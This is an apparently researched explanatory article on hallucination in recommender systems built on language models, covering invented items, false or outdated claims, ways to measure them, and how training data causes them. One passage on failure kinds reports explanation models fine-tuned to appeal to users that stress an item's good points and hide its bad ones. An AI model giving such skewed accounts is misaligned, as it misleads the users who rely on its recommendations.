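# Hallucination in recommender systems built on language models: causes, medical and legal harm, knowledge graphs and output checking

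## What these recommenders are and what counts as hallucination

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular user, such as films on a streaming service or products in a shop. Researchers and companies have recently begun to build recommenders on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that are trained to predict the next piece of text and can write text on request. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) list Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and systems at ByteDance and Kuaishou among those already in use, and note that recommenders have also reached healthcare and education. An LLM-based recommender can hallucinate, which means that it produces output that reads as fact but is false, or that has no support in its input or in any trusted source. For example, it may name a product that does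 not exist or give a made-up reason for buying a real one.

In 2025 the BBC reported on two tourists in Peru who were planning to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a place in the Andes that does not exist. A local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard the pair and stopped them, according to Saueurs (2026) in the Euronews article *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*. They had paid about €140 to get to a remote rural road. Gongora Meza had seen the recommendation on a screenshot, and ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* reports that he told the BBC the name combined two places with no relation to the description. Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations* includes his warning that a traveller who follows such advice can end up at 4,000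 metres with no oxygen and no phone signal.

None of the three accounts identifies the AI tool. It was probably a general chat assistant, which would have had no list of destinations to choose from and would be a recommender only in a loose sense. Much of the evidence from medicine and law also concerns such assistants. The canyon is still a good first case, because it probably came about in the same way that a shop's recommender comes to offer a product nobody makes.

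### Scoring a list and writing a name

A conventional recommender starts from a catalogue, the full set of items it is allowed to recommend. *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. For a user *u* and each item *i* in the catalogue, the model computes a score that estimates how much *u* will want *i*. The system drops the items the user already has, sorts the rest by score and returns the top *N*. The recommendations may be poor, and the system may well promote a fake product if a seller has listed one, but it cannot make up an item because every recommendation comes from the catalogue.

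An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the input describes a user's last ten films and asks for another. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the title is complete. No step checks a catalogue unless developers add that check. A title appears because its tokens were likely to follow one another. In the same way, a model generating text about trekking in Peru can produce "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a place that does not exist, because those words are likely to follow one another in that context.

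Li and colleagues explain that large platforms filter items in stages because running their best model on millions of items would take too much computation. Rules that need little computation first cut the millions to a few hundred, and the best model processes only those. An LLM that writes an item's identifier directly could replace all the stages with one. With 1,000 different tokens and identifiers ten tokens long, there are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible identifiers, yet the model chooses among only 1,000 options at each step. Li and colleagues add that an LLM has general knowledge from its training, which gives it some basis for recommending new items that nobody has clicked on yet.

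A catalogue of ten million items uses one in 10²³ of those identifiers, and the model can recommend a nonexistent item by generating any of the others. Training strongly favours the identifiers of real items, so the model makes this error far less often than random choice would, but training alone doesn't guarantee that it never will.

Only some recommenders that use an LLM run this risk. Wang and colleagues classify them by what the language model does. In an *LLM-based recommender*, the language model itself produces the recommendation, sometimes through a conversation and sometimes as an agent that calls search tools and revises its choice. In an *LLM-enhanced recommender*, the language model only supplies input to a conventional model. It might turn item descriptions into numerical features, infer a user's profile from past behaviour, or generate synthetic interactions where real ones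 are scarce. The conventional model still ranks a fixed list, so an LLM-enhanced recommender cannot invent an item.

It can still hallucinate at an earlier stage, and that may be harder to notice. For example, the language model might write in a user's profile that they are a keen runner because they bought one pair of shoes as a present. The ranking would then shift towards running gear, but the user would never see the false sentence and so couldn't object to it.

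Some designs fall between the two. A developer can put a list of candidate items into the input and ask the LLM to choose from it. This helps, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model may still write a name from outside the list. Or the developer can ask about one item at a time and accept only "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues class this design with conventional scoring, even though an LLM writes the answer. That seems right, because the item's name comes from the catalogue, not from the model. It is therefore useful to find out which component of a system writes the name that the user sees.

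### Four kinds of failure

Hallucinated recommendations come in four kinds, and a check that catches one kind can easily miss another.

An *invented item* is a recommended item that is not in the catalogue. In July 2025 the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian travel operator, carried an AI-generated article on the island's best hot springs that listed Weldborough Hot Springs among its seven entries. Weldborough has a cold river but no hot springs. Saueurs reports a steady stream of disappointed visitors, including a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour to see the springs. The list also included the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, so a reader who looked up that entry and confirmed it might have trusted the rest.

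For recommenders in the narrow sense, the usual test for hallucination is whether the item exists in the catalogue. *Beyond Utility* (2024), an evaluation of LLMs as recommenders, defines hallucination as recommending items outside the item set, because the platform cannot offer them to anyone. A real film that the streaming service does not carry therefore counts as a hallucination. This rule is sensible for a shop, but it groups a minor stock problem with the recommendation of something that does not exist. A name can also match something in the catalogue without settling which item the model has recommended, as in Li and colleagues' example of Apple the fruit and Apple the company.

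A *false claim about a real item* passes any check on names. Dana Yao used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen in Japan, and it gave 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down. The mountain and the ropeway are real, but the ropeway had already closed when she needed it, and ZME Science recounts that she and her companion were stuck at the top. A borderline case is Layla, a travel-planning app that once placed an Eiffel Tower in Beijing, which could be called an invented attraction or a false claim about a real one. The label matters because a search for "Eiffel Tower" in a worldwide list of landmarks would find a match and miss the error.

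The *unsupported claim about the user* mostly turns up in explanations. For example, a bookshop's recommender might offer a customer a cookbook "because you are a vegetarian" when the record shows only that they once bought a book about lentils. Even if the customer is a vegetarian, the claim is a hallucination under the definition above because nothing available to the system supports it. Another customer with the same record may eat meat. Wang and colleagues warn that LLMs can produce explanations that are both inaccurate and persuasive, and they list the loss of contextual information about the user among the causes. This kind of hallucination is more serious when the item is a drug and the unsupported claim is that the patient has no allergies than when the item is a book, where it may seem the least serious of the four kinds.

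Another kind of hallucination is the *fact that was once true*. An AI tool sent Judy Gauthier and her family to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains, and she later learned from Facebook that the trail had been out of use for 18 months. The medical equivalent would be a drug that regulators have withdrawn. A model trained on text from before the withdrawal could go on recommending it and accurately describe what doctors used to think. This kind belongs in its own category because the training text need not contain any mistakes, so cleaner data would not help. The system needs a way to learn what has changed since the text was written.

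All four differ from a recommendation that is accurate but unsuitable. ZME Science mentions an Alaska itinerary, first reported by the Huffington Post, for a traveller who had called a helicopter ride non-negotiable. The itinerary left out the ride and scheduled a drive straight after 24 hours without sleep, but as reported it contained no invented place or false statement. Conventional recommenders often make unsuitable suggestions too, and their developers have long had ways to measure this. Wang and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which developers fine-tune a model to write explanations that appeal to the individual user, and the model learns to emphasize an item's good points and pass over the bad ones. Each sentence may be correct, but the explanation as a whole still gives the user a skewed view of the item.

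An unsuitable recommendation can become a hallucination when the system also claims that the item is suitable. Recommending a real, correctly described painkiller to a patient who should not take it is unsuitable. If the text also says that the painkiller is safe for this patient, it makes an unsupported claim about the user. In a milder example, the Tasmanian article included Liaweenee, a real place with a record low of −14.2°C, in a list of hot springs. Liaweenee would be a strange suggestion for a day out, but including it in that list also implies that it has a hot spring.

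### How surveys have framed the problem

Li and colleagues' 2023 survey has a short section on hallucination. They gave the example of a user who wastes time travelling to a recommended restaurant that does not exist, and they expected severe losses when the recommendation concerns a drug, a medical treatment or an investment. These warnings were not based on measured cases, but the later case of the Peruvian canyon matched the restaurant example almost exactly.

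Both remedies proposed in the survey aim to ensure that recommended items exist. One arranges the valid item identifiers in a tree and makes the model follow its branches. The other retrieves real items first and has the model work from those. Either would help with the restaurant, but neither would protect a patient from a wrongly recommended drug that is real, as such drugs often will be.

Later work is still concerned with recommendations of items that don't exist, but also with gaps in the model's knowledge. *Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) warns that LLM-based recommenders can produce "entirely fictional" recommendations and lack current and specialised knowledge. By 2026, Wang and colleagues had reviewed more than 200 studies and made factuality one of six dimensions of a trustworthy recommender, along with robustness, fairness, explainability,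 controllability and privacy. They distinguish two factuality problems. *Fictional items* are titles or descriptions that correspond to nothing real. *Knowledge hallucination* occurs when the model has thin or outdated information about the domain, and it leads to false explanations and unrealistic reasoning.

The first category covers invented items. The second covers outdated facts and false claims about real items, but only partly covers claims about the user, because Wang and colleagues discuss misleading explanations under explainability. The four kinds are therefore slightly more detailed, but the survey's two categories are more useful for choosing a remedy. A developer can rule out invented items by letting the system show only items that match the catalogue. No equivalent method exists for false statements in free text. The methods that Wang and colleagues list for knowledge hallucination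 give the model better information but don't guarantee that it will use that information correctly.

### The main remedies and their names

A *knowledge graph* is a database of facts stored as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Laurel Falls, located in, Smoky Mountains). *Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM-based Recommendation* stresses that such facts are structured and editable. When a trail closes, someone can change one triple without retraining a model.

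*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means looking up relevant records and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The records may come from a knowledge graph, a product database or a collection of documents. The input then contains current facts, but the model can still write something that the records do not support.

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an already trained model on data for a particular task, such as users' histories paired with the items they chose next. *Recommender Systems in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) lists it as one of three ways to adapt an LLM to recommendation, alongside pre-training and prompting. Fine-tuning can teach a model the patterns of a domain, but any facts the model learns this way are not updated after training. If the target texts contain details that are missing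 from the inputs, a mismatch known as source-reference divergence, fine-tuning can also train the model to add details of its own.

*Grounding* is the general term for tying output to real items or to facts in a trusted source. It includes RAG and methods that control generation itself, such as constrained decoding, which blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid item. Constrained decoding is often combined with semantic IDs, short learned codes that stand for items in place of their titles. In *output checking*, the system tests a finished recommendation against a catalogue, a source or a rule before anyone sees it or acts on it. To check claims in prose, it may use an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. When support is lacking, the system can decline to recommend, which researchers call *abstention*. A travel assistant that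 had searched a reliable gazetteer for the Sacred Canyon of Humantay would have found no entry, and could have told the two tourists so before they paid for the ride.

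## Measuring how often a recommender invents items or reasons

Invented items and invented reasons need separate measurements, because a developer can check an item against the catalogue but must decide what counts as evidence before checking a reason. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes out-of-catalogue items as an entirely new evaluation problem that older accuracy measures do not capture.

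### Looking names up in the catalogue

The developer runs the recommender for a sample of users, extracts the titles from its output and normalises them, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters. The share of titles that match nothing in the catalogue is the rate of invented items. *Beyond Utility* ignores case, spaces and special symbols when matching, and treats any title that still fails to match as imaginary. Its metric should read:

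hallucination rate = (1/|R|) Σᵤ (1/K) Σᵢ 1(i ∉ I)

Here |R| is the number of lists, K is the number of items in each and I is the catalogue. The inner sum runs over the items in one user's list, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula printed in the paper has i ∈ I instead, which gives the share of real items. This must be a misprint, because the paper's text defines the metric as the proportion of fabricated items, with smaller values being better. The results also fit only the corrected version, since GPT-4o scored 0.0046 on beauty products, which under the printed formula would mean that more than 99% of its recommendations did not exist.

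The rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o invented between 0.26% and 0.46% of its items across four datasets, and Mistral 7B between 4% and 23%. The paper reports that every model other than Mistral stayed below 5%, although its table shows Claude 3 Haiku at 6.6% on films. The task was also easy, because each prompt contained 20 candidates and the model only had to choose among them. An unmatched title was therefore usually a copying error, such as leaving out part of a title, merging two titles or getting a product's capacity wrong.

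Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, showed four newer models a user's 30 most recent items and asked them to name ten more from memory, without a list of candidates. Between 0.6% and 2.7% of the film titles they named were missing from a catalogue of 62,423 films. The range was 11.6% to 38.7% for local businesses on Yelp and 49.3% to 61.0% for toys on Amazon. Ravikumar attributes the difference to the models having memorised film titles, which occur all over the web, whereas most toys appear only on retail pages. *SRBench* (2026) reports far lower rates, generally below 0.01%, for locally run Llama models that received users' full histories. A rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the catalogue and what the prompt contained.

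Some of the missing toys may be real but absent from the dataset. To tell which, a developer can also match the titles against a broader database. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (2023) looked up recommended films in IMDb and found about 95% of those from GPT models, 87% of those from Vicuna and 81% of those from Baize. These figures are lower bounds on the share of real films, because a misspelt title also fails to match. For models that write semantic IDs, the lookup is exact, and *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders with Collaborative Tokenization* (2025) counts a code sequence as hallucinated if it belongs to no item.

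### False alarms and false matches

If a model writes "Se7en" and the catalogue has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)", a strict comparison will count the film as invented. Many developers therefore use fuzzy matching, which accepts titles that are similar enough.

Fuzzy matching can also accept items that don't exist. The popular token-set score is perfect whenever one title contains all the words of the other, so an invented "Wooden Train with Talking Dinosaur" would match a catalogue entry called "Wooden Train". The token-sort score puts the words of each title in alphabetical order and compares the whole strings, so the extra words in the invented title lower its score. But the extra words in the catalogue entry for *Se7en* also lower the score for a correct match.

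Ravikumar compared several matchers with a human annotator's judgements on 201 titles. One matcher was an LLM that chose which of eight possible catalogue entries, if any, was the same item. In the table, a negative bias means the matcher found too few titles in the catalogue and so overcounted invented titles.

| Matcher | Real items recognised | Bias, all titles | Bias, Amazon toys |
|---|---|---|---|
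| Exact match, ignoring accents | 49.6% | −31.3 points | −42.3 points |
| Token-sort, score of 90 or more | 62.0% | −22.9 points | −37.2 points |
| Token-set, score of 90 or more | 95.3% | +14.4 points | +28.2 points |
| LLM judge | 87.6% | −4.0 points | −1.3 points |

The token-set rule does even worse when it searches the whole catalogue, which is how developers normally use it. It then matched 93.8% of the Amazon titles to catalogue items, while the annotator matched 48.9%. The same output would have an invention rate of 6% by the rule and 51% by the annotator.

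Researchers often choose a matcher by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Ravikumar shows that F1 is a poor guide here, because a rule that accepts every title scores 0.78, well above the 0.66 of exact matching, yet would never report an invention. The LLM judge made 24 errors. It failed to recognize 16 real items and accepted 8 invented ones, so many of the errors cancel out in the overall invention rate. This doesn't help when judging a single title, so a matcher that is good enough for an audit may still be too unreliable to block individual recommendations.

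Editions are harder to check than spellings because people can disagree about whether, for example, a model has invented an item if it recommends the 1,000-piece version of a jigsaw that the shop sells with 500 pieces. The LLM judge made most of its errors on such numbered and sized variants. For films, the release year helps. *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders* (2024) required both title and year to match when it compared models' suggestions with those of Reddit users, but accepted the title in any language that IMDb lists, so "A Prophet (2009)" counted as "Un prophète (2009)". For products, the developer has to decide in advance whether the wrong size is the wrong item, as it clearly is when the size is a drug's dose.

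The catalogue can also be out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often coding models name software packages that don't exist, a related task with public registries as the catalogue. Earlier versions of the study used package lists from 2025, and some names were wrongly counted as invented because the name used in code differs from the package's registered name. When Churilov checked the live registries and removed such errors, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

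A developer who knows how often a matcher errs can correct the reported rate with a formula from epidemiology. Suppose the matcher flags 90% of invented titles but also 5% of real ones. If it flags 10% of all titles, the true rate is about (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5.9%. But if it flags 3%, the same calculation gives a negative rate. For films, three of Ravikumar's four corrected rates were negative, and the hand-labelled sample contained only three titles from outside the catalogue.

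### How much a test can show

Suppose a recommender produces 50 lists of ten items, and 15 of the 500 titles match no known item. The invention rate is 3% per item. But users see whole lists, and if the errors are independent, the chance that a list contains at least one invented item is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

Errors may well cluster, for example because some users like obscure things. In Ravikumar's test, 52.1% of the toys that Mistral Large recommended to users with more popular tastes were in the catalogue, compared with 28.2% for the other users. In the example, the 15 errors could all fall in two lists (4% of the lists) or each in a different list (30%). The developer has the lists, so counting the affected ones is better than assuming that errors are independent.

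An error rate based on only 15 errors is also imprecise. For 15 errors in 500 titles, a 95% Wilson interval, the kind Churilov uses, runs from 1.8% to 4.9%. If errors are independent, between 17% and 39% of ten-title lists would contain at least one error. The interval is too narrow if errors cluster by user, because ten titles for one user then provide less information than one title each for ten users. Ravikumar allows for this by resampling whole users when calculating the intervals.

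A test that finds no errors needs the same care. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A recommender that makes no errors in 300 trials could therefore still have a true rate of about 1%, and at that rate nearly 10% of ten-item lists would contain an invented item. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after *n* trials without an error is 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 error-free trials to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

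The rate also depends on whether the developer divides by items named or by responses. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five models per package named (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a study of models that recommend add-on "skills" for AI agents, similarly attributes the same model's low rate of 6.5% to its returning no skill on 52.5% of prompts. Declining is often better than inventing, but a recommender that declines half the time is of limited use, so a report should include both how often the model invents items and how often it declines.

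Repairing a recommender's output can also hide its errors. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026), in *BanglaShop-CRS*, tested recommenders on shopping conversations in Bangla. When the model had the full catalogue in its prompt, they removed invalid products from its list and prompted it up to twice to fill the gaps. This is sensible in a working system, but the developer has to count the invalid products before removing them. Otherwise the measured rate of invented products will be zero, however often the model invents them.

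### Scoring reasons one statement at a time

An explanation usually makes several claims, and some may be true while others are false. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, therefore split each explanation into single statements. They use the customer's own review of the item as evidence. In their example, a customer writes that a sweater has a cute design, feels cheap and runs true to size, and mentions the sister who received it as a gift. An LLM extracts the three statements about the sweater, labels each with a topic and a sentiment, and leaves out the sister. A fixed rule then joins the statements into a reference explanation.

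Let *e* be the reference, with statements s₁ to sₘ, and let *e′* be the recommender's explanation, with statements s′₁ to s′ₙ. A judge model *f* scores how well a text supports a statement.

precision = (1/n) Σₖ f(s′ₖ, e)

recall = (1/m) Σₗ f(sₗ, e′)

Suppose the recommender writes that the sweater has a cute design, runs true to size, is warm and keeps its colour in the wash. The review supports two of these four statements, so precision is 50%. The explanation covers two of the three statements in the reference, so recall is 67%. Precision measures unsupported claims, but recall is also useful because a recommender could reach high precision by making the same safe remark about every item.

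Kabongo and Guigue tested six models on five categories of Amazon reviews: toys, clothes, beauty, sports goods and mobile phones. Average precision ranged from 4.38% for NRT, an older recurrent network, on toys to 32.88% for XRec, which uses Llama 2, on sports goods. Recall ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%. Yet BERTScore F1, a common measure of how similar two texts are, was between 0.81 and 0.90. None of the six models uses a current LLM, so the exact precision figures have little bearing on recommenders built now. The mismatch between low precision and recall and high BERTScore matters more, because developers still use text similarity to evaluate explanations.

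### Why text similarity misses falsehood

BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. It gives "the material feels cheap" and "the material feels luxurious" a high score although they contradict each other, because three of the four words are the same and the words that differ both describe quality. BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, have the same weakness. They also penalise a true explanation that makes a different point from the reference, and Deldjoo and colleagues note that a recommendation may have no single correct explanation.

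The format of the references probably raised the similarity scores further in this experiment. The rule that builds them uses stock phrases such as "The user would appreciate this product because", which a model can copy to raise its score. BERTScore and precision are on different scales, so the size of the gap between 0.90 and 33% means little. The rankings are more informative. XRec was among the worst models on text similarity, but according to the LLM judge it had the highest precision in four of the five categories. If those judgments are correct, a developer choosing by similarity would have rejected the model whose statements were best supported in most categories.

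### How far to trust the low scores

A precision of 33% means that the customer's review supported a third of the model's statements. The rest may still be true, since a sweater can be warm without the customer saying so. In the datasets, a review contains about five statements on average, while all the reviews of an item together contain between 51 and 85, though many of these must be repeats. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can guess which points a particular customer will mention, and even someone who knew the product well would often guess wrong. Because reviews leave so much out, they are also poor training targets.

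Xie, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation*, used a looser test that accepts support from any training review of the same product. They tested four of the same models (NRT, Att2Seq, PETER and PEPLER) on reviews of films, hotels and restaurants, and found support for 10.0% to 44.5% of the explanations. Their own system, which retrieves existing reviews before it writes, reached 80.1% to 88.8%. They scored whole explanations on different data, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But most of the older models' explanations failed even with many more reviews to support them, which suggests that omissions in a single review account for only some of the unsupported explanations.

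The looser test is also flawed because one mistaken reviewer is enough to support a false claim. Xie and colleagues write that they check whether the explanation entails a review, but a review supports an explanation only if the review entails the explanation. Anyone who reuses the test should check which direction it runs.

The judge may also be unreliable. Kabongo and Guigue used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and give no figure for its agreement with people. They also scored the statements with an entailment model, which again gave low precision but ranked the models differently. On mobile phones, the LLM judge put XRec first with 32.3% and NRT last with 11.1%, while the entailment model put NRT first with 24.8% and XRec last with 10.4%. This is partly because the entailment model compares statements in pairs, whereas the LLM judge is given the whole reference. The reversal still weakens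 the argument from rankings, because XRec does badly on both text similarity and entailment. A developer could choose between judges as Ravikumar did for titles, by labelling a few hundred statements by hand and picking the judge whose overall rate is closest to the hand-labelled rate.

Kabongo and Guigue also subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, and XRec's average was below zero in four of the five categories. This result is hard to explain by omission alone. If the entailment model is reliable, many of XRec's statements must have conflicted with the review. Even so, a conflict may only mean that XRec predicted the customer would like the fit when the customer disliked it.

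### True statements that are the wrong reasons

An explanation can be accurate about the item and still misjudge the user. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a recommender that suggests a prison drama to someone who likes warm, funny films. The film's themes of hope might appeal to this viewer, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering. Wang and Liu call this a *preference-inconsistent explanation*. It overlaps with the unsupported claim about the user, since praising the suffering as a reason to watch implies that this viewer wants to see it.

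Let G be the set of features that the explanation mentions, A the set of the item's true attributes, and H the set of features that the user has liked before. Let g(f) be the strength of the user's preference for a feature f, and τ a threshold.

- An explanation contains a *factual hallucination* if some f in G is not in A.
- It is *preference-inconsistent* if some f in G is not in H and g(f) < τ.

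The threshold leaves room for new interests, because a feature the user has never mentioned still passes if it is close enough to what they like. Wang and Liu estimate g because nobody can observe it directly. A language model turns each feature into a vector, and the estimate is the cosine similarity between that vector and the average vector of the features the user has praised in reviews. The threshold is 0.4. Each of the two error rates is the average share of an explanation's features that fail the corresponding test.

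Wang and Liu compared seven systems, all using Llama-3.1-8B. G-Refer, which retrieves evidence from a graph, did fairly well on facts but badly on preferences. On books, 11.2% of its features were factually wrong and 45.5% failed the preference test. Wang and Liu's own system, PURE, selects evidence that suits the user before the model writes anything, and its rates were 9.8% and 16.8%. PURE's advantage was larger on Yelp, where its rates were 7.3% and 12.1%, compared with 18.6% and 55.2% for G-Refer. A false feature can count in both rates, because the definition of preference inconsistency does not require the feature to be true. Even if every false feature also failed the preference test, 34.3% of G-Refer's features on books were true but unsuited to the user.

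To check the preference metric, 15 graduate students compared explanations from PURE and G-Refer for 450 recommendations. Excluding ties, the metric matched the students' preference 92.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the metric can identify which of two explanations suits a user better, but it doesn't establish that 16.8% is the right rate. The metric may also favour PURE somewhat, because PURE selects its evidence partly by vector similarity to the user's history, which is close to what the metric rewards.

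A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by not letting the model write reasons. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) treats explanation as a ranking task, in which the system chooses from existing statements. If the candidates are all statements about the recommended item, the system cannot invent a new one, and the developer can measure how well it ranks them for each user. If the candidates come from the whole dataset, the system may still choose a statement that is true only of another product.

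## How training data teaches unsupported claims

The models that Kabongo and Guigue tested learned to write explanations from customer reviews. A review contains details that a model cannot work out from its input, and training rewards the model for producing them anyway. This mismatch between the input (the source) and the text the model should learn to produce (the reference) is called source-reference divergence. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) treat it as the main way in which data cause hallucination.

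### Careless pairing and inherent mismatch

Training text can diverge from its source data because of how the dataset was assembled. WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write short biographies, pairs the fact box from each of 728,321 Wikipedia articles with the article's first sentence. Software made these pairs automatically, according to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues found that 62% of the sentences mention something the box lacks (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019).

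Dhingra and colleagues give the example of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His Wikipedia infobox lists his dates, birthplace, occupation and instrument, and the sentence paired with it adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. From many such pairs, a model can learn that a musician's biography usually names a band, but it can't learn from the infobox which band to name. The researchers made up an output that puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead. It got a BLEU score of 0.79, higher than the 0.71 for a correct sentence that just called him a drummer.

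People who write reference texts by hand also add unsupported details. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, studied a dataset in which crowd workers turned lists of attributes into restaurant descriptions. One list placed a coffee shop called Cotto on the riverside, but a worker wrote that it was in the city centre. Up to 40% of the data has information missing or added.

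Better matching and checking could remove errors like these, but some tasks call for responses that go beyond the input. Ji and colleagues give the example of open-ended conversation, where a good reply often contains an opinion or a fact that is not in the input. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined standard benchmarks for systems that should base their replies on supplied knowledge. More than 60% of the responses in the benchmarks contained hallucinations, and models trained on them amplified the problem.

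A shop's reviews can easily contain both sorts of mismatch. If the shop lists the wool and cotton versions of a sweater together, a complaint about the cotton one may become the training target for the wool one. The developer can fix this by separating the versions. A customer may also mention giving the sweater to a sister, a detail that is missing from the model's input and that cleaning the data can't add.

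### How true reviews lead to false claims

Several older explanation models, including NRT and PETER, receive little more than a user number and an item number. A training example might pair the input "user 482, item 907" with the target "so soft, and it kept me warm all winter".

Suppose a developer trains such a model on 1,000 reviews, each of a different sweater, and 300 of them contain the word "soft". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that customers call a sweater soft exactly when it is soft. Suppose also that nothing in the input marks which sweaters are soft, leaving aside for now what the model might learn about a particular item number. The model then has to give "soft" the same probability *p* for every sweater. Training looks for the *p* that makes the 1,000 reviews most likely, which means maximising

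log L(p) = 300 log p + 700 log(1 − p)

The slope of the log-likelihood is 300/p − 700/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.3. The best-fitting model therefore gives "soft" a probability of 0.3 for every sweater, whether cashmere or coarse wool. A model that rarely produces "soft", with p = 0.01, would fit the reviews much worse, with a log-likelihood of about −1,389 instead of −611.

Every review in the example is true, so a search for false statements in the training data would find nothing. Yet most of the model's claims about softness will be false. If the software samples words according to their probabilities, it will call about 300 of the 1,000 sweaters soft. Its choice doesn't depend on whether a sweater is soft, so only about 90 of the 300 will be soft and about 210 won't.

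If the software always chooses the most likely word, the result depends on how the remaining probability of 0.7 is divided among the alternatives to "soft", which has a probability of 0.3. If all of it belongs to one continuation, such as ending the sentence, the model never generates "soft". It then makes no false claims about softness, but it doesn't help someone looking for a soft sweater. If the 0.7 is spread over "warm", "cute", "cheap" and many other words, each below 0.3, the model describes all 1,000 sweaters as soft and is wrong about 700 of them. Xie and colleagues note that explanation models tend to produce repetitive remarks that would fit almost any product, and always choosing the most likely word may be part of the reason.

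The model makes a different number of claims when it samples words than when it always picks the most likely one, but only 30% of its claims that a sweater is soft are correct either way, because neither method supplies the missing fact.

### What an item number can carry

Real models can do better than this because, during training, they learn a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each item number. If 36 of item 907's 40 reviews call it soft, training will adjust the vector until the model gives "soft" a probability near 0.9 for that item. The input then carries evidence of softness from other customers' reviews, although no person could read it there.

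This works best for common features of products with plenty of reviews. In the five Amazon datasets that Kabongo and Guigue used, the average product has only about 9 to 13 training reviews. If one customer in twenty would mention that a sweater loses its shape in the wash, the chance that none of nine reviewers mentions it is 0.95⁹, or 63%. A new product has no reviews, so the model can rely only on what is true of sweaters in general. An item vector also cannot encode that a particular customer was buying for a sister.

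Experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that learned vectors only partly fix the method. Every product in their test set also appeared in the training set, so the models had a chance to learn about each one. Even so, fewer than half of the older models' explanations passed the entailment test, which checks whether other reviews of the same product support them. A variant of PETER also received one topic word from the customer's real review. Its share of supported explanations was 40.0% for films, 32.6% for hotels and 59.4% for restaurants, compared with 29.0%, 17.5% and 44.5% for ordinary PETER. The direction of the entailment test is in some doubt, but that doubt applies equally to both versions. One extra word would probably not have helped so much if the vectors had already carried the information. A working recommender can't be given this word, because the customer has not written the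 review yet.

### When a language model writes the training text

A developer might try to get cleaner training targets by having an LLM rewrite the reviews, but the LLM can add unsupported claims. In *RDRec*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 each review and asked for one sentence on the user's preference and one on the item's attributes. The prompt included no option for reviews that revealed neither. From one very short review, Llama 2 produced a rationale that praised "engaging storylines", "immersive sound effects" and "smooth gameplay", none of which the review mentioned.

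RDRec then trains a smaller model, T5-small, to reproduce such rationales from a user or item number. The evidence now has two gaps, because the review doesn't support the rationale and the number doesn't support the review.

Another rationale that Wang and colleagues present as a success also looks like a hallucination. A customer wrote that the item was cute for a nephew who loved trucks, but not worth buying unless the child liked "the book" or construction. Llama 2 described the item as a colourful picture book about construction vehicles, and the paper praises this kind of description as relatively objective. But other customers called the item a toy, and one wrote that it was a "fun little toy to match the book", so Llama 2 had probably described a toy as a book.

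RDRec recommended well despite such errors. When picking items that a user had not yet tried, it beat the next-best system by 12% to 42%, depending on the product category and the measure. A developer who checked only recommendation accuracy would have seen no sign of the errors. In one case, RDRec recommended the right item with the explanation "Absolutely great product", although the customer's own review advised against using it to paint a full nail.

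Text written by an LLM can also feed back into a recommender again and again. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, simulated this with data on films from MovieLens, books from Amazon and local businesses from Yelp. They tested three systems:

- LLMRec, in which GPT-4o writes profiles of users and items.
- Cold-Item Aug, in which GPT-4o makes up interactions with items that nobody has tried yet.
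- A-LLMRec, in which OPT-6.7B, a smaller and older model, names the items to recommend.

The researchers trained each system on the earlier part of the data and divided the rest of the timeline into five periods. In each period, the system recommended to each active user as many items as that user had actually consumed. The simulation added these recommendations to the user's history as if the user had chosen them, then retrained the system for the next period.

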